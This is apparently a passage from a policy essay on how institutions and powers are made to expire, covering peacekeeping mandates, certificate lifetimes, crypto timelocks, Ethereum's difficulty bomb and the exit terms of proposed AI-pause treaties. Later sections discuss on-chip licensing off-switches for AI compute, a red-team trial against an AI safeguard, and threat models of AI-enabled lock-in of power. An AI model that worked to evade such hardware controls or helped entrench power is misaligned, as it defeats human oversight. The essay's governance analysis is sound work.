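At the end of November there was still no agreed replacement for UNIFIL. Lebanon wants the force to stay, and Israeli troops still occupy large parts of southern Lebanon. Israel argues that UNIFIL failed to stop the armed group Hezbollah from building up its forces. Israel National News' *UNIFIL warns of fragile security situation ahead of January 2027 withdrawal* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States also oppose a replacement force.

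European governments have made competing proposals. Ya Libnan's *Replace UNIFIL with a mission designed to deliver peace* (2026) describes a French and Italian plan to lead a coalition supporting the Lebanese army, and says Germany has suggested a force with an EU mandate. Kossaify's *UN committed to role in Lebanon despite end of UNIFIL* (2026) reports that the UN's peacekeeping chief promised in September that the organisation would keep some role in the country.

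UNIFIL counts as "renewed" until the end of December. After that, it will count as "ended" if the mandate lapses and nobody takes over its duties, or as "carried over" if a European force does much the same work. The Council set the closing date before finding anyone to take over, so the mandate may end on schedule but leave civilians worse off.

### Why some bodies close cleanly

| Body | Closing date | What remained | Outcome |
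|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Aeronautics Board | End of 1984, on time | Foreign routes, subsidies, mergers, consumer rules | Ended for domestic fares and routes; carried over for the rest |
| Resolution Trust Corporation | End of 1995, a year early | $7.7 billion in assets, and future thrift failures | Carried over |
| Treuhandanstalt | End of 1994 | Contracts, land and debts | Carried over |
| Yugoslavia tribunal | End of 2017, seven years late | Prisoners, witnesses and archives | Carried over; the Mechanism continues by default |
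| UN force in Lebanon | Due at the end of 2026 | Peacekeeping duties with no agreed successor | Renewed since 1978 |

The American and German agencies all closed on schedule and without a crisis, but only the Civil Aeronautics Board's closure ended a major power. The two sales agencies had a finite stock of assets, so they became less useful with every sale. Airline regulation could have gone on indefinitely, but Congress ended it by removing the Board's powers before closing it. By 1983, anyone campaigning to save the Board would have been defending an office that no longer controlled domestic fares or routes.

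Many employees at all three agencies could also expect to move with the remaining work. This probably reduced resistance, though three cases are too few to separate its effect from that of a shrinking workload. At the Board, the leadership's support may have mattered more.

The Yugoslavia tribunal had a finite task too, and it eventually accounted for all 161 people it indicted. But some of its prisoners are serving life sentences, and witnesses may need protection for as long as they live. The UN Security Council created a new organisation for these duties, with its own judges, prosecutor and budget. The Department of Transportation and the FDIC, by contrast, had plenty of other work, so the duties they inherited could shrink without anyone having to close another institution.

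Leftover duties are therefore safer with an existing body, where one can do them. If they need a new body, its mandate should end by default on a set date, and each duty should have a named recipient before then. Otherwise the new body may last indefinitely, like the Mechanism, or close with nobody ready to take over, as may happen in Lebanon.

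## Making authority expire by technical means

People have to carry out laws, treaties and closing plans, but a power that works only through a digital key, certificate or licence can end without anyone acting. If the computer that checks it rejects it after a set date, the power ends without a vote or court ruling. Anyone who wants to keep the power has to get a replacement or change the computer's software.

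### Certificates and access tokens

When someone opens a bank's website, their browser checks the site's certificate, a file in which a trusted company confirms that the site belongs to the bank. After the certificate expires, the browser shows a warning instead of the page until the bank installs a new certificate.

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and browser makers, at first let certificates last up to 60 months. Its *Ballot 193* (2017) cut the limit from 39 months to 825 days, and the limit later fell to 398 days. No member voted against *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which cuts the limit further. According to the IT consultant Hicks, it has been 200 days since March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

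Issuers can also revoke a certificate early, much as a legislature can repeal a law, but this is much less reliable. Issuers sometimes miss their own revocation deadlines, and a browser has to check with another server whether a certificate is still good. If that server doesn't respond, many browsers load the page anyway. Expiry works like a sunset clause and needs no message from anyone, so a shorter life limits how long a thief can use a stolen certificate.

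Computer programs often prove their authority with access tokens, which work like temporary passes. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes strict time limits for tokens that AI agents pass to one another. An agent can shorten the limit when it delegates a task but cannot lengthen it, and a delegated permission works only while every earlier one in the chain remains valid. If the first token has an hour left, no token derived from it can work longer than that. The idea comes from macaroons, an earlier kind of token whose holder can add restrictions but not remove them.

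The holder of an expiring token cannot extend it, whereas Nepal's constituent assembly could vote itself more time. If a task takes longer, whoever granted the authority has to grant it again. The system records each renewal but does not limit how many there can be.

### Timelocks, shared keys and puzzles

Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies have timelocks, which Spark describes as time limits that the network's own rules enforce. The network rejects attempts to spend locked coins before a set time. A funder could use a timelock to limit a body's budget, by putting coins where the body can spend them immediately and the funder can reclaim them after two years. The body could move all the money elsewhere before then, so a timelock works better for releasing money than for ending control over it.

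Another method splits a key among several holders so that a minimum number of them must act together. Suppose five people share the key that renews a power, and each has a 90 per cent chance of favouring renewal, independently of the others. The chance of renewal is 99 per cent if it requires at least three of them, 92 per cent if it requires at least four, and 59 per cent if it requires all five. As with treaties, renewal is less likely when more parties must agree, but losing one or two pieces of a shared key could also end the power by accident.

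*Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) proposes using shared keys to keep a message secret until a set date. It also describes time-lock puzzles, which need no trusted key holders. The puzzle's creator multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n. The solution is a^(2^t) mod n, which is the remainder after squaring a starting number a, t times in a row, and dividing by n. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so adding more computers barely speeds up the solution.

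For example, let p = 7, q = 11, a = 2 and t = 10. Someone who knows that n is 77 but doesn't know its factors has to start with 2 and square ten times, keeping the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The creator, who knows p and q, can instead divide 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by (p − 1)(q − 1), which is 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can work them out from n.

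The timing of a time-lock puzzle is imprecise, because the delay starts only when someone begins computing and depends on the speed of their computer. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle meant to take about 35 years. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing, and a second team was close behind, as Rivest acknowledged in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*.

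A time-lock puzzle could release an institution's secret records after the institution closes, but it cannot revoke a key that someone already has. Ending the holder's power requires the system that checks the key to stop accepting it.

### Chips that stop without a licence

Several researchers want to control advanced AI through the chips that run it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Every circuit generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the circuit checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the circuit blocks an essential function when none is left. An old licence can't be reused because the next request has a different number.

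The chip stops by default, since an "off" signal might never reach a hidden or disconnected chip. Thousands of separate circuits make tampering difficult because a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of a leading AI chip.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that an authority that issues time-limited licences can stop a developer by refusing to renew them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls a similar system a "pause button". Some draft AI treaties would divide control of such a switch, or of a model's weights, among several states.

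*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a software update might add licences to existing chips. Building controls into new hardware would take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to deploy widely enough.

These licences limit the chip's user but not the authority that issues them. If the authority closed without handing over its key, the chips would all stop working once their allowances ran out, so everyone who relied on the chips would have a strong reason to keep the authority open.

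### Ethereum's difficulty bomb

The best test of a technical deadline comes from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network launched in 2015. At first, miners added each block of transactions by solving a computational puzzle and were rewarded with new coins. Ethereum's developers planned to switch to proof of stake, in which people who have deposited coins add the blocks instead. The switch would end the miners' income, so the developers wanted to stop them from keeping the old system going.

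Ethereum's developers added code, soon known as the difficulty bomb, that would make mining puzzles harder until mining became impossible. Tual (2015), in *Ethereum Protocol Update 1*, promised that the code "elegantly guarantees a hard-fork point in the next 16 months". A hard fork is a software change that is incompatible with the previous version.

Haynes, Klopfenstein and Nag explain that the extra difficulty doubles every 100,000 blocks, or about every 15 days at the normal speed of one block per 13.3 seconds. The network's usual adjustments hide the effect for a long time. Blocks then slow down noticeably, and within months the network would freeze. Developers postponed this six times, each time by releasing software that subtracted a larger number from the block count used in the calculation.

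| Upgrade | Date | Added delay | Why people wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantium | 16 October 2017 | 3 million blocks | Proof of stake was late and blocks were slowing |
| Constantinople | 28 February 2019 | 2 million | Proof of stake was still not ready and blocks were slowing again |
| Muir Glacier | 2 January 2020 | 4 million | Blocks had slowed sooner than expected |
| London | 5 August 2021 | 0.7 million | The bomb was about to return |
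| Arrow Glacier | 9 December 2021 | 1 million | Developers now hoped to switch by June 2022 |
| Gray Glacier | 30 June 2022 | 0.7 million | Developers needed about 100 more days to prepare |

These delays add up to 11.4 million blocks, or nearly five years. Each took effect only because the people running Ethereum's software installed a new version. Beiko (2022) warned in *Gray Glacier Upgrade Announcement* that anyone who did not upgrade would be stuck on an incompatible network under the old rules. The bomb would soon have frozen that network. Blockworks' *Ethereum Activates ‘Grey Glacier’ Hard Fork, Merge Likely in September* reports that only a small fraction had failed to upgrade in time.

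Miners wanted the delays so that they could keep mining, and users wanted a working network. Even the strongest supporters of proof of stake needed more time to finish it. In *EIP-4345*, the proposal for the fifth delay, Beiko, Hancock and Rush (2021) wrote that if the switch to proof of stake was not ready by June 2022, "the bomb can be delayed further".

The bomb gave developers some leverage over miners. Ethereum's *EIP-649*, which first delayed the bomb, also cut the miners' reward from five coins per block to three, and the second delay reduced it to two. A participant in the forum discussion *EIP-1234 vs EIP-1227* recalled that miners disliked the first cut but accepted it because they needed the delay. Congress has similarly used renewal deadlines to attach limits to surveillance powers.

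Ethereum switched to proof of stake on 15 September 2022, almost six years after the original deadline. New software ended mining before the difficulty bomb could. Some miners prepared a version of Ethereum that kept mining, and *Ethereum miners behind proposed fork say they've dismantled the 'difficulty bomb'* (Locke, 2022) reports that they had removed the bomb from it. Ethereum Classic, a rival network that split off in 2016, had removed its bomb in May 2018 because, according to *ECIP 1041* (Artamonov, 2018), it had no plans to adopt proof of stake soon.

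Zoltu (2018) argued in *EIP-1240* that Ethereum's difficulty bomb was unnecessary, because miners follow users and coins that nobody uses are worthless. The outcome supports this argument, since most users stayed with Ethereum after the miners' version launched.

### Bitcoin's cuts and Zcash's fund

Bitcoin's software halves the miners' reward of new coins about every four years. The reward started at 50 coins per block in 2009 and fell on schedule in 2012, 2016, 2020 and 2024, when it reached 3.125. Miners could write software that skips a cut, but people who own bitcoins have good reason to reject it, since extra coins would reduce the value of theirs.

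Zcash, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy, has similar cuts, and those of 2020 and 2024 also took place, according to OneKey. But Zcash extended an allocation that was due to end in November 2024. Since November 2020, a development fund had received 20 per cent of the new coins in each block. CryptoSlate's *Zcash community approves decentralized grant allocations with 20% block reward* describes the decision to keep setting aside the same share, but for grants instead of direct payments to organisations.

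That arrangement also had an end date. Zcash's *ZIP 1016* warned that without action, the money would stop in November 2025, which could leave developers short of funds. After coin holders voted, the network extended the 20 per cent share until the next cut in the reward, expected in 2028. ZecHub's *Zcash Shielded News* reports that 12 per cent goes to grants that coin holders control and 8 per cent to community grants.

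Both endings were part of the same software, so technical difficulty does not explain why only one held. Cancelling a cut would have created extra coins at the holders' expense, while extending the fund only redirected coins that miners would otherwise have received. The developers who benefited from the fund were also well placed to propose extending it and to write the code.

### Who controls the next key

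A technical expiry moves the decision about renewal from whoever holds the power to whoever can issue a new key or change the software. Browser makers have the final say over how long web certificates last. Ristić recounts that when issuers rejected shorter lifetimes in 2020, Apple imposed the 398-day limit anyway. Its browser has so many users that issuers had to comply.

A designer needs to know who will control renewal and whether they will want the power to end. If a government runs its own licensing server, it can extend its authority as easily as a US president continues a national emergency. An independent key holder is a stronger check, but will probably still renew if expiry would cause widespread harm. Ethereum's difficulty bomb threatened everyone who used the network, so nobody with influence wanted it to take full effect. Bitcoin's scheduled cuts to mining rewards hurt miners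 but protect the coin holders whose support the miners need. An expiry is more likely to bind if it ends the power without ending services that other people depend on.

### When a renewal fails to arrive

A technical expiry can also take effect when nobody wants it. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for tens of millions of people, including customers of O2 in Britain and SoftBank in Japan.

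Shorter terms make such accidents more likely. If each renewal has a one in 1,000 chance of being missed, the chance of at least one accidental expiry over ten years is about 1 per cent with 398-day certificates, 7 per cent with 47-day certificates and 97 per cent with daily licences. Akamai, which sells internet security services, argues that 47-day certificates will make manual renewal unworkable. Automation should reduce the error rate, but a single fault in it could stop many renewals at once.

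Ethereum's third postponement followed a mistake of this kind. The bomb became noticeable in October 2019, earlier than developers had expected. *EIP-2384* (Conner, 2019) forecast that blocks would take 20 seconds by the end of December and more than 30 from February. The upgrade already planned for early December did not include a delay, so developers had to release another less than four weeks later. *EIP-2387* (Ethereum Improvement Proposals) attributes the problem to the bomb's design, which mixed it with the network's normal speed control and made its effects hard to predict.

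Designers have to decide whether a system stops or continues when a renewal doesn't arrive. If it stops, an enemy can shut it down by cutting its connection or destroying the key needed to renew it. If it continues, whoever holds power through the system can keep that power by blocking the message that would end their authority. Stopping is safer when misuse would be worse than an interruption, but it could be disastrous for a system that runs a hospital.

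Petrie's chips would stop working when their licences expire, but each licence would last for days, so that people could restore a lost connection or carry new licences to the site by hand. This grace period would also let someone keep using the chips after the authority refuses a renewal. Backup copies of the licensing key reduce the risk of losing it but give thieves more places to steal it from. Petrie therefore suggests requiring several parties to act together and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not unlock them all.

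## How proposals for pausing AI would end the pause

Governments that agree to limit AI will want to know when the limits end, but most proposals focus on the limits themselves. Four of the more detailed proposals also discuss what happens later. Finke considers how to end a treaty that caps the computing power used to train an AI model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full draft treaty that would halt progress towards AI smarter than humans at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards such AI as a threat to human survival.

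William MacAskill's draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) would put the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) under joint control. AGI here means AI that can do almost any economically useful task more cheaply than people. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

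All four proposals are mainly about safety. A deliberative pause would also give humanity time to decide what it wants, but someone would still have to decide when to end it.

### What would have to be true first

A relaxation condition is a stated test that, once met, loosens or ends the limits in an AI agreement. In Finke's model, meeting the condition raises the cap on computing power, probably in several steps, and raising it high enough amounts to ending the treaty. Finke found no such test to copy in older treaties.

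Finke judges possible conditions on four points. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks the real danger, even if companies work hard to meet it on paper. Verifiability is whether every government can tell that the condition has been met. Sovereignty is whether a state that changes its mind can leave, since a state that can't is more likely to cheat. Precedent is whether earlier treaties have successfully used something similar.

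Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments expect large economic gains from AI but fear it about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The fear makes them more willing to accept intrusive or untested rules, and the expected gains make it costly to keep the limits longer than necessary.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
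|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

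Preparedness, the only type that scores high on accuracy, covers both research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with problems such as cyberattacks or mass unemployment. It is hard to define in a treaty. Governments could appoint an expert council, but they might disagree with it about which risks matter or how much risk to accept.

A technical test would be more definite, but a system can pass one and still be unsafe. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system. None succeeded on all ten test questions, but several people did within five days of the developers opening the challenge to the public.

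Counting incidents has a different flaw, because anyone who wants to keep the limits could cause an incident. A good record under the limits would also be weak evidence of what more powerful systems would do without them.

In the discussion that accompanies their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending its limits on AI. The field of alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts would need to agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. There would also need to be strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. The treaty's articles include none of these conditions, so a government that thought they had been met could not use them to demand an end to the limits.

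In *AI 2040*, the slowdown ends once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). From the early 2030s, the United States and China raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause when AIs match the most brilliant humans, and set those AIs to work on alignment. Around 2040 they give aligned AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of everyday policy.

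Alignment may not be enough for the last step, because the AIs may also need to be good at philosophy. In a comment on *AI 2040: Plan A*, one of its authors said that by then people should mostly be leaving the remaining philosophical problems to the AIs. The author conceded that making AIs competent enough for this could be very difficult, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully.

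Finke would impose limits on AI immediately and give a new organisation five years to propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic harm to society. The model is the ozone treaty of 1985, which mainly committed countries to research, with binding limits following two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would start with the limits because AI moves much faster. Deferring the conditions is sensible given how little experts agree on now, but governments would sign without knowing the conditions under which the limits could be relaxed.

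### How long the limits would last

Under Finke's proposal, if the parties could not agree on the organisation's conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Finke does not explain why the periods should be five and two years. The main argument for a fixed term is that it is simple and familiar, and can serve as a stopgap. Its main weakness is that companies expecting the limits to lapse could spend the last years preparing to expand immediately afterwards.

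A fixed cap on computing power also weakens during the term, before any vote to loosen it, because developers learn to do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the cap would match one that would have needed about 240 times as much computing power at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better training methods and let officials tighten the cap.

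One proposed treaty to pause AI has no end date, and its drafters expect the halt to last perhaps decades. They argue that nobody can fully test an alignment method in advance, because it has to work the first time an AI is powerful enough to take over. The parties would hold a review conference every three years, but only the executive council, initially the United States and China, could amend the treaty.

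The draft does put a short sunset on emergency powers. If waiting would be dangerous, the director of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the limits on computing power or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The clause doesn't stop the director from making the same change again on day 31, but either council member could veto it. This is a much stronger check than the US National Emergencies Act.

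MacAskill's proposed treaty is an interim arrangement modelled on Intelsat. "Definitive arrangements" must replace its terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. The fixed year is useful because members could otherwise delay the deadline by disputing whether AGI existed.

The AI Futures Project wants a slowdown long enough to make AI safe but short enough to finish before the agreement collapses. Thomas Larsen of the project spoke of stretching development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer, starting with the tendency of arms-control agreements to break down. The group also thinks inspectors could find about 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest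 would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Finally, better chips and methods would eventually let small, easily hidden facilities train dangerous AI.

The group also considered a complete halt, which it calls Plan S. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes its view that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade and restart the race. The authors prefer a halt to the extent that the deal would be stable and more capable AIs would add danger without helping safety research much. One of them replied to a critic that Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

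*AI 2040* puts the chance of its proposed agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If that risk stayed constant and applied equally to a full halt, a 30-year halt would have about a one in seven chance of surviving intact. That risk is a strong argument against relying on a very long halt. But it doesn't make AI safe any sooner, and governments that expect the deal to collapse may be tempted to declare success early.

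### Leaving before the end

Finke would let a state withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. One such event would be a country outside the treaty getting enough chips to match the leading members and starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. At that speed, a member that gave notice as soon as construction began would be free of the cap just as its rival was ready to begin training, and a member that noticed the construction late would still be bound. Four months is fairly short for a treaty's notice period, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements.

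Without such an outside rival, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause. Invoking such clauses has caused disputes in other treaties, whereas the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was relatively successful and bound its members for about 14 years before any could leave. If each member judged for itself what counted as extraordinary, the clause would let members rely on one another for only about four months at a time, despite the five-year term.

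Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice to make sure that a departing state cannot compete, whereas Finke wants it to be able to. During those months, the state would have to disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or send them abroad under supervision. Even after it left, the other members could respond with sabotage or military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence.

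*AI 2040* describes a deal that would be expensive for everyone to leave. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so each country's computers are within easy reach of its rival. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own computers to keep the other from seizing them.

MacAskill's wider proposal has similar protections against the United States, where half the data centres would be. Leaders of all nine founding members would have access to switches that shut the centres down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The draft treaty includes neither protection. MacAskill calls the proposal a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but the other founders' leverage would come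 from these two protections if the United States refused to give up control.

### When governments disagree

| Proposal | What would end the limits or interim terms | If nobody acts | Who decides | If governments disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finke | Agreed conditions, or the end of five years | Limits end | All parties | Limits end unless they agree on two more years |
| Scher and colleagues | An amendment; the treaty sets no test | Limits continue | The United States, China and any later council members | Limits continue |
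| MacAskill | New terms, due five years after AGI or in 2045 | Not stated | Probably two thirds of votes, as for amendments | Not stated |
| *AI 2040* | Near certainty that AIs are aligned, around 2040 | Not stated | Mainly the United States and China | They bargain; if the deal collapses, they destroy their computers |

Finke's default favours whoever wants to resume development, because the pause ends unless every treaty member agrees to extend it. The treaty's assumed members are China and the 32 NATO countries. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of supporting an extension, all 33 would agree only about 3 per cent of the time. Finke mentions that a smaller group of members could decide instead, which would make an extension much more likely.

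In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the default favours whoever wants the halt to continue. Either the United States or China could keep the limits for ever, even if almost everyone else thought AI was safe. The UN's residual war-crimes tribunal is hard to close for the same reason. The rule fits Scher and colleagues' belief that ending the halt too early could kill everyone, but it would also let a country that was behind in AI block progress for its own advantage.

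MacAskill's treaty does not specify what happens if the members miss the deadline. The interim terms would probably continue, as Intelsat's did. MacAskill's terms give the United States 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone and to block any amendment, so it would have little to lose from delay. If the treaty cut the American share by default when talks failed, Washington would have a reason to finish on time.

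The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also makes the lack of a decision procedure its main objection to *AI 2040*. It quotes a scene set in 2031, when a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents "bargain and threaten" and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critic argues that an agreement should limit this kind of bargaining, especially when either side could wreck the other's economy by forcing the destruction of its computers, but doubts that any procedure could satisfy both countries.

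One author replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and still thought its choice was best. The group would welcome a better design, but thought even a loose agreement with open research would be better than the present race. The critic answered that the looseness would discourage governments from signing. China might force the destruction of everyone's computers if its economy depended on them less, the critic argued, or an unstable American president might do it for reasons unrelated to AI. Radar can show that a country has launched nuclear missiles, but a warning about dangerous AI would depend on experts who often disagree.

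The critic is right about the gap but probably too pessimistic about filling it. Scher and colleagues propose a rule that treats both countries equally: medium-sized training runs may use only methods on an approved list, and either country can veto an addition. Under that rule, the Chinese company's method would have stayed off the list until both governments accepted it, without any threats. The same rule could apply to the handover in 2040, when a mistaken decision might be impossible to reverse. The rule would not stop either country from wrecking the deal for unrelated reasons, and the country that gained more from delay would have the stronger bargaining position.

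## Whether a guardian of the pause would stand down

Lifting the limits on AI would not remove the body that enforced them. A guardian could keep its inspectors, its access to every large data centre and its power to stop other people's work long after the danger had passed. No such guardian has ever existed, so any forecast has to rest on what determined whether other institutions stood down.

### Five questions about the expiry date

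Anyone judging a guardian's promise to close can ask five questions, roughly in order of importance. Who will have the power to use force on the expiry date? Who can change the sunset clause, the clock or the keys? Who gains from renewal? Can outsiders see whether the task is done? What will happen to the guardian's members after it closes?

Force decides the outcome if every other safeguard fails. Caesar could ignore the usual limits on a Roman dictator because he commanded the larger army, but he still needed soldiers who would obey him. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that some coups succeed because the army or the security forces join in or stand aside. If AI systems loyal to the rulers replaced those forces, there would be no soldiers or officers who could refuse an order.

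They also list what a dominant institution would have to prevent to stay dominant: others building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or settling in space beyond its reach. Preventing these would take much the same surveillance as finding a secret AI project, so the tools a guardian needed to enforce the pause would also help it stay in power.

An expiry clause is weak if the holder of the power can rewrite it, as Nepal's constituent assembly did. The holder may also be able to argue that the time limit never started. US law requires a president to end "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress authorises them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes the precedent of the 2011 air strikes in Libya, which government lawyers argued did not count as hostilities. A guardian whose term ran until "the emergency" ended could similarly argue every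 year that the emergency continued. Locks are also weak if the institution they are meant to restrain holds the keys. Those on American nuclear weapons stop an individual from firing one without authorisation, but they do not restrain the military as a whole.

The gains from renewal would probably grow during a pause. As researchers learned more about what AI could do, permission to use it would become more valuable, and so would the office that granted it. Governments that the guardian treated well would want it to stay, as would any country that expected to lose the AI race if it resumed.

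Anyone could see that the Resolution Trust Corporation had almost finished, because less than 2 per cent of its assets remained. Danger from AI has no such measure, and a guardian that estimated the danger itself would be judging whether it was still needed. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests a partial answer for a project run by the US government. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe and a different team would manage it. At set checkpoints, the project would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe, and a board with legal authority from Congress could refuse permission.

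The pause's other task, letting humanity decide what it wants, would be even harder to check, because nobody could observe when humanity had finished deciding.

The members also need a tolerable life after they leave. Joe Slovo's offer to protect white officials' jobs or pensions served this purpose in South Africa. Members might have made powerful enemies while in office, and those who expected prosecution after leaving would have a strong reason to stay. A general amnesty would remove that reason but would also protect anyone who had abused the office.

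### How ten years could become forty

MacAskill calls the worst case "lock-in escape velocity", where a group uses short-term control to gain longer and longer control, until its control is permanent. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, he imagines the leaders of a world government who will very probably keep power for ten years. They use that time to make another 20 years likely, and then use the 20 to secure 40 more. They don't need to plan for permanent rule at the start, because they might at first want only to stay in office and begin locking in particular laws or values much later.

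Finnveden and colleagues explain why this could be easier than seizing permanent power at once. The rulers can spread the work over time, wait for better technology and postpone the decision about what to make permanent. Some of the hardest work also comes early. Once a society has set up central enforcement of international agreements, for example, making that system last many times longer might take little extra effort. A guardian would already have done much of this work by enforcing the pause.

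A body may never end if its chance of ending falls at each expiry date. Suppose a guardian has a 40 per cent chance of ending at its first expiry date, and the chance halves at each later one, to 20 per cent, 10 per cent and so on. The probability that it never ends is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × ..., or about 39 per cent. If the chance stayed at 40 per cent, the guardian would be certain to end eventually.

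| Expiry dates passed | Still in place if the chance stays at 40% | Still in place if the chance halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 48% |
| 3 | 22% | 43% |
| 5 | 8% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 39% |

A falling chance of ending does not always make a body permanent. If the chance fell more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its first value, the guardian would still end eventually. That could take a very long time, because it would have an 11 per cent chance of surviving 100 expiry dates.

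Lengthening the term at each renewal is dangerous even if the chance of ending at each expiry date stays at 40 per cent. If terms doubled from 10 years to 20, 40 and so on, 64 per cent of guardians would be gone within 30 years, but some of the rest would last so long that the average life would be infinite. The average would be finite only if the chance of ending at each date exceeded 50 per cent.

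Past experience gives some reason to doubt that the chance would fall this way. Carpenter and Lewis found no steady decline in the risk of closure as American agencies aged. Regimes that hoped to last forever have also failed, often because of foreign armies, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. But a world guardian would have no foreign enemies, and its AI systems would not grow old. Not aging may matter less than it seems. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if people did not age. If so, other people remove most dictators, and it matters a great deal whether anyone would still have the means to remove the guardian.

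### Every plan has a near twin

In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter known as Thane argues more broadly that any plan that would avoid both an AI disaster and a concentration of power has an otherwise identical version in which the people carrying it out keep the power. Thane thinks it would always be rational for them to choose that version.

In Thane's privacy example, the scenario would forbid AI companies from storing some of their users' conversations. If the United States and China dropped that rule but kept the rest of the deal, they could monitor almost everyone. The equivalent change to a guardian's mandate would be to remove its expiry date.

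One of the scenario's writers replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a group of governments, some of them democracies, would be much less bad than a single dictator. The critic who started the discussion doubted that democracies other than the United States would have much say, because China would object to any arrangement in which they could outvote it.

Thane is right that good intentions are not enough, but "always" is too strong. In Intelsat, the United States had the option of a nearly identical plan that kept its majority, but it needed its partners' cooperation and gave the majority up. Thane concedes that a well-informed public might insist on the better plan, but is pessimistic that it would. Thane also concedes that someone might design a plan whose leaders could not collude, but cannot see how. Intelsat suggests that such a plan is possible when outsiders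 control something the leaders cannot replace.

### Short pauses that people mean to renew

MacAskill also describes a hopeful version of the same process. The country leading in AI could pause its most advanced work for one month, and might then decide it needed another month, and later several more. He thinks a country could do this alone without losing its lead, whereas a pause of several decades would be much harder to start. Each decision would also draw on new evidence and better advice from AI.

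He suggests a similar approach to writing a constitution for the world after AGI, which would settle questions such as who owns resources in space and what rights AIs have. Delegates from every country would have one month. If they needed longer, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate it. Renewal would often be the desired result here, whereas in most of the cases in earlier sections it meant that a sunset had failed to end something.

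Monthly renewal makes a long pause fragile. If each renewal has a 99 per cent chance of success, the pause has only about a 30 per cent chance of lasting ten years, because it has to survive 119 votes. If each term is instead twice as long as the last, starting at 1 month and ending at 64, the pause needs only six renewals to last more than ten years, and its chance of doing so rises to 94 per cent.

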